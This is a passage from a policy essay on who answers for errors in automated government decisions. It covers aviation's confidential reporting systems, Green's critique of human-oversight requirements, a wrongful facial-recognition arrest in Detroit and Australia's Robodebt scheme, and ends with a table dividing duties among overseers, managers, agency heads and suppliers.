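The three distinctions mainly protect people who try something new. An overseer who accepts a plausible output in good faith is not reforming or experimenting, so they cover her less clearly than they cover a colleague who overrides it. Like Italy's protection for acts, they could make overriding a correct decision seem safer than accepting it.

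### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation's reporting systems were meant to change a different behaviour, keeping quiet about mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then set up a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could punish them, so NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976.

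NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. This protection from penalties doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. These limits stop pilots from using a report to excuse habitual carelessness.

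The best evidence is on how often people report mistakes. Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of aviation safety specialists, records about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Mistakes can hardly have become 65 times as common, so controllers must have become much more willing to report them. It is harder to establish whether reporting prevented accidents, because accidents are rare and aviation was becoming safer for other reasons too.

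A benefits agency could copy the arrangement by having another public body receive officials' reports of their own missed errors and wrongful overrides. Covering both would avoid the bias of protecting officials only for overrides. The reports would also help claimants, because the agency could correct decisions that nobody had appealed. For the agency to make those corrections, the receiving body would have to pass on the claim number while withholding the official's name, but a manager could often identify the official from the claim number. The agency would therefore need a firm rule against using the reports for discipline.

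### Green's case against relying on overseers

These protections assume that a well-treated official can supervise the software. Green (2022) doubts this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

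Green observes that governments permit controversial algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them, and argues that people can't do this reliably. They follow wrong recommendations, override right ones, and often trust a system more when it provides an explanation, even a worthless one. London police judged facial-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. If Green is right on both points, human oversight makes bad systems acceptable even though they remain unsafe.

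Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation and disciplined two officers, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they had chosen to use the system. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the same shift of blame.

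Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that any proposed overseers would improve decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval.

The strongest evidence against Green's second premise comes from child protection. Staff in Allegheny County rejected many of the tool's mistaken scores, as Green acknowledges, and the workers in Grimon and Mills's trial probably outperformed their algorithm, so the premise is too broad. But the bail judges and Swedish caseworkers mostly did worse than their algorithms, so an agency can't assume its own officials will do better. Someone has to test them, as Green proposes.

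These replies don't refute the premise about blame, because Green argues that leaders would escape responsibility even if overseers were reliable. The good team described at the start still left 600 errors when its software got 3,000 claims wrong. Those officials did well, and whoever bought the software should explain the 600 errors.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard test for both sides, because its worst failures happened far above the officials who handled cases. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated data matching to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year unless she supplied other evidence. Suppose she earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income. Averaging would show A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights,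 so she would appear to have hidden income throughout her claim.

Benefits depended on what people had actually earned each fortnight, so a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. The Federal Court, in approving a settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Before the scheme, officers investigated most such mismatches themselves, often by contacting employers. The scheme saved money largely by removing that work and leaving people to disprove their debts.

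In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal to cabinet did not disclose this. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, "did nothing of substance" when she learned of information revealing the illegality.

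In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the department's leaders to explain how the scheme was producing false debts, but they did not stop it. She had the information and competence to recognise the error but not the authority to correct it. The leaders had both the warnings and the authority. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, they resembled the official who has seen the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway.

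Holding the officials to account took years. In September 2024, a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, two of whom had headed departments, had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The government could not impose employment sanctions on those who had already left, so seniority and a timely resignation protected officials more than any good-faith rule did.

Robodebt supports Green's view that responsibility belongs with the institution, but it also exposes a weakness in the remedy. The department had lawyers, a cabinet process and an ombudsman, but its leaders withheld from them the information they needed. A written justification would have helped only if someone outside had been able to read the legal advice. The agency also lost a safeguard when it removed human checks, because officers who phoned employers could have found that many of the debts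 were false.

Leaders may have an incentive to keep doubts off the record. In 2018, external lawyers gave the Australian government draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and officials never had it finalised. Italy's 2026 law could encourage similar behaviour because it presumes that politicians acted in good faith if the responsible officials signed the measure and nobody had given a formal opinion against it. The presumption can be rebutted, but a minister who never asks for an opinion starts in a stronger position than one who asks and receives a warning.

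### Who answers for what

A fair division gives each duty to whoever can carry it out.

| | Must do | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Make the required checks and listed interventions, record the decisive evidence, and report any lack of time, data or authority | Skipping a check she could have made, or deciding clearly against evidence she had seen, whether she accepted or overrode |
| Manager | Set workloads that leave time for checks, reply to reports by a deadline, and keep penalties in proportion | Impossible quotas, ignored warnings, and orders to release doubtful outputs |
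| Head of the agency | Confirm the legal basis, test officials and software together before launch, publish the results and legal advice, and suspend a faulty system | An unlawful or untested system, too few staff, and advice withheld from ministers or the public |
| Supplier | Disclose error rates and known weaknesses, announce changes before they take effect, and repair faults | Concealed faults, unannounced changes, and missing data that the system treats as zero |

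Suppose the software wrongly refuses a claim although the file contains an employer's letter that contradicts the tax record. An unannounced update from the supplier had stopped the software from flagging such conflicts. The official had five minutes for the file and didn't reach the letter. She had reported the workload two months earlier, and her manager had not replied. The manager and the supplier are at fault, and she isn't. If she had been given 20 minutes and never opened the file, she would be at fault instead of the manager, but the supplier would still have to answer for the update.

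An investigator should examine the system and the workload before the official's conduct, because it is easy to stop at the person who clicked "accept" when the investigation starts there. The Italian courts divide liability by each person's contribution, so one person's fault doesn't excuse the others. An agency's disciplinary rules could do the same.

The claimant shouldn't have to wait while the agency, the supplier and the official argue over who is liable. The agency legally made the decision, so it should correct the refusal and pay what it owes without requiring the claimant to prove that anyone was careless. It can then recover money from the supplier under the contract, and from the official only if the official acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The contract has to set out the supplier's liability before the software goes into use, because a supplier is unlikely to accept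 it voluntarily after a scandal.
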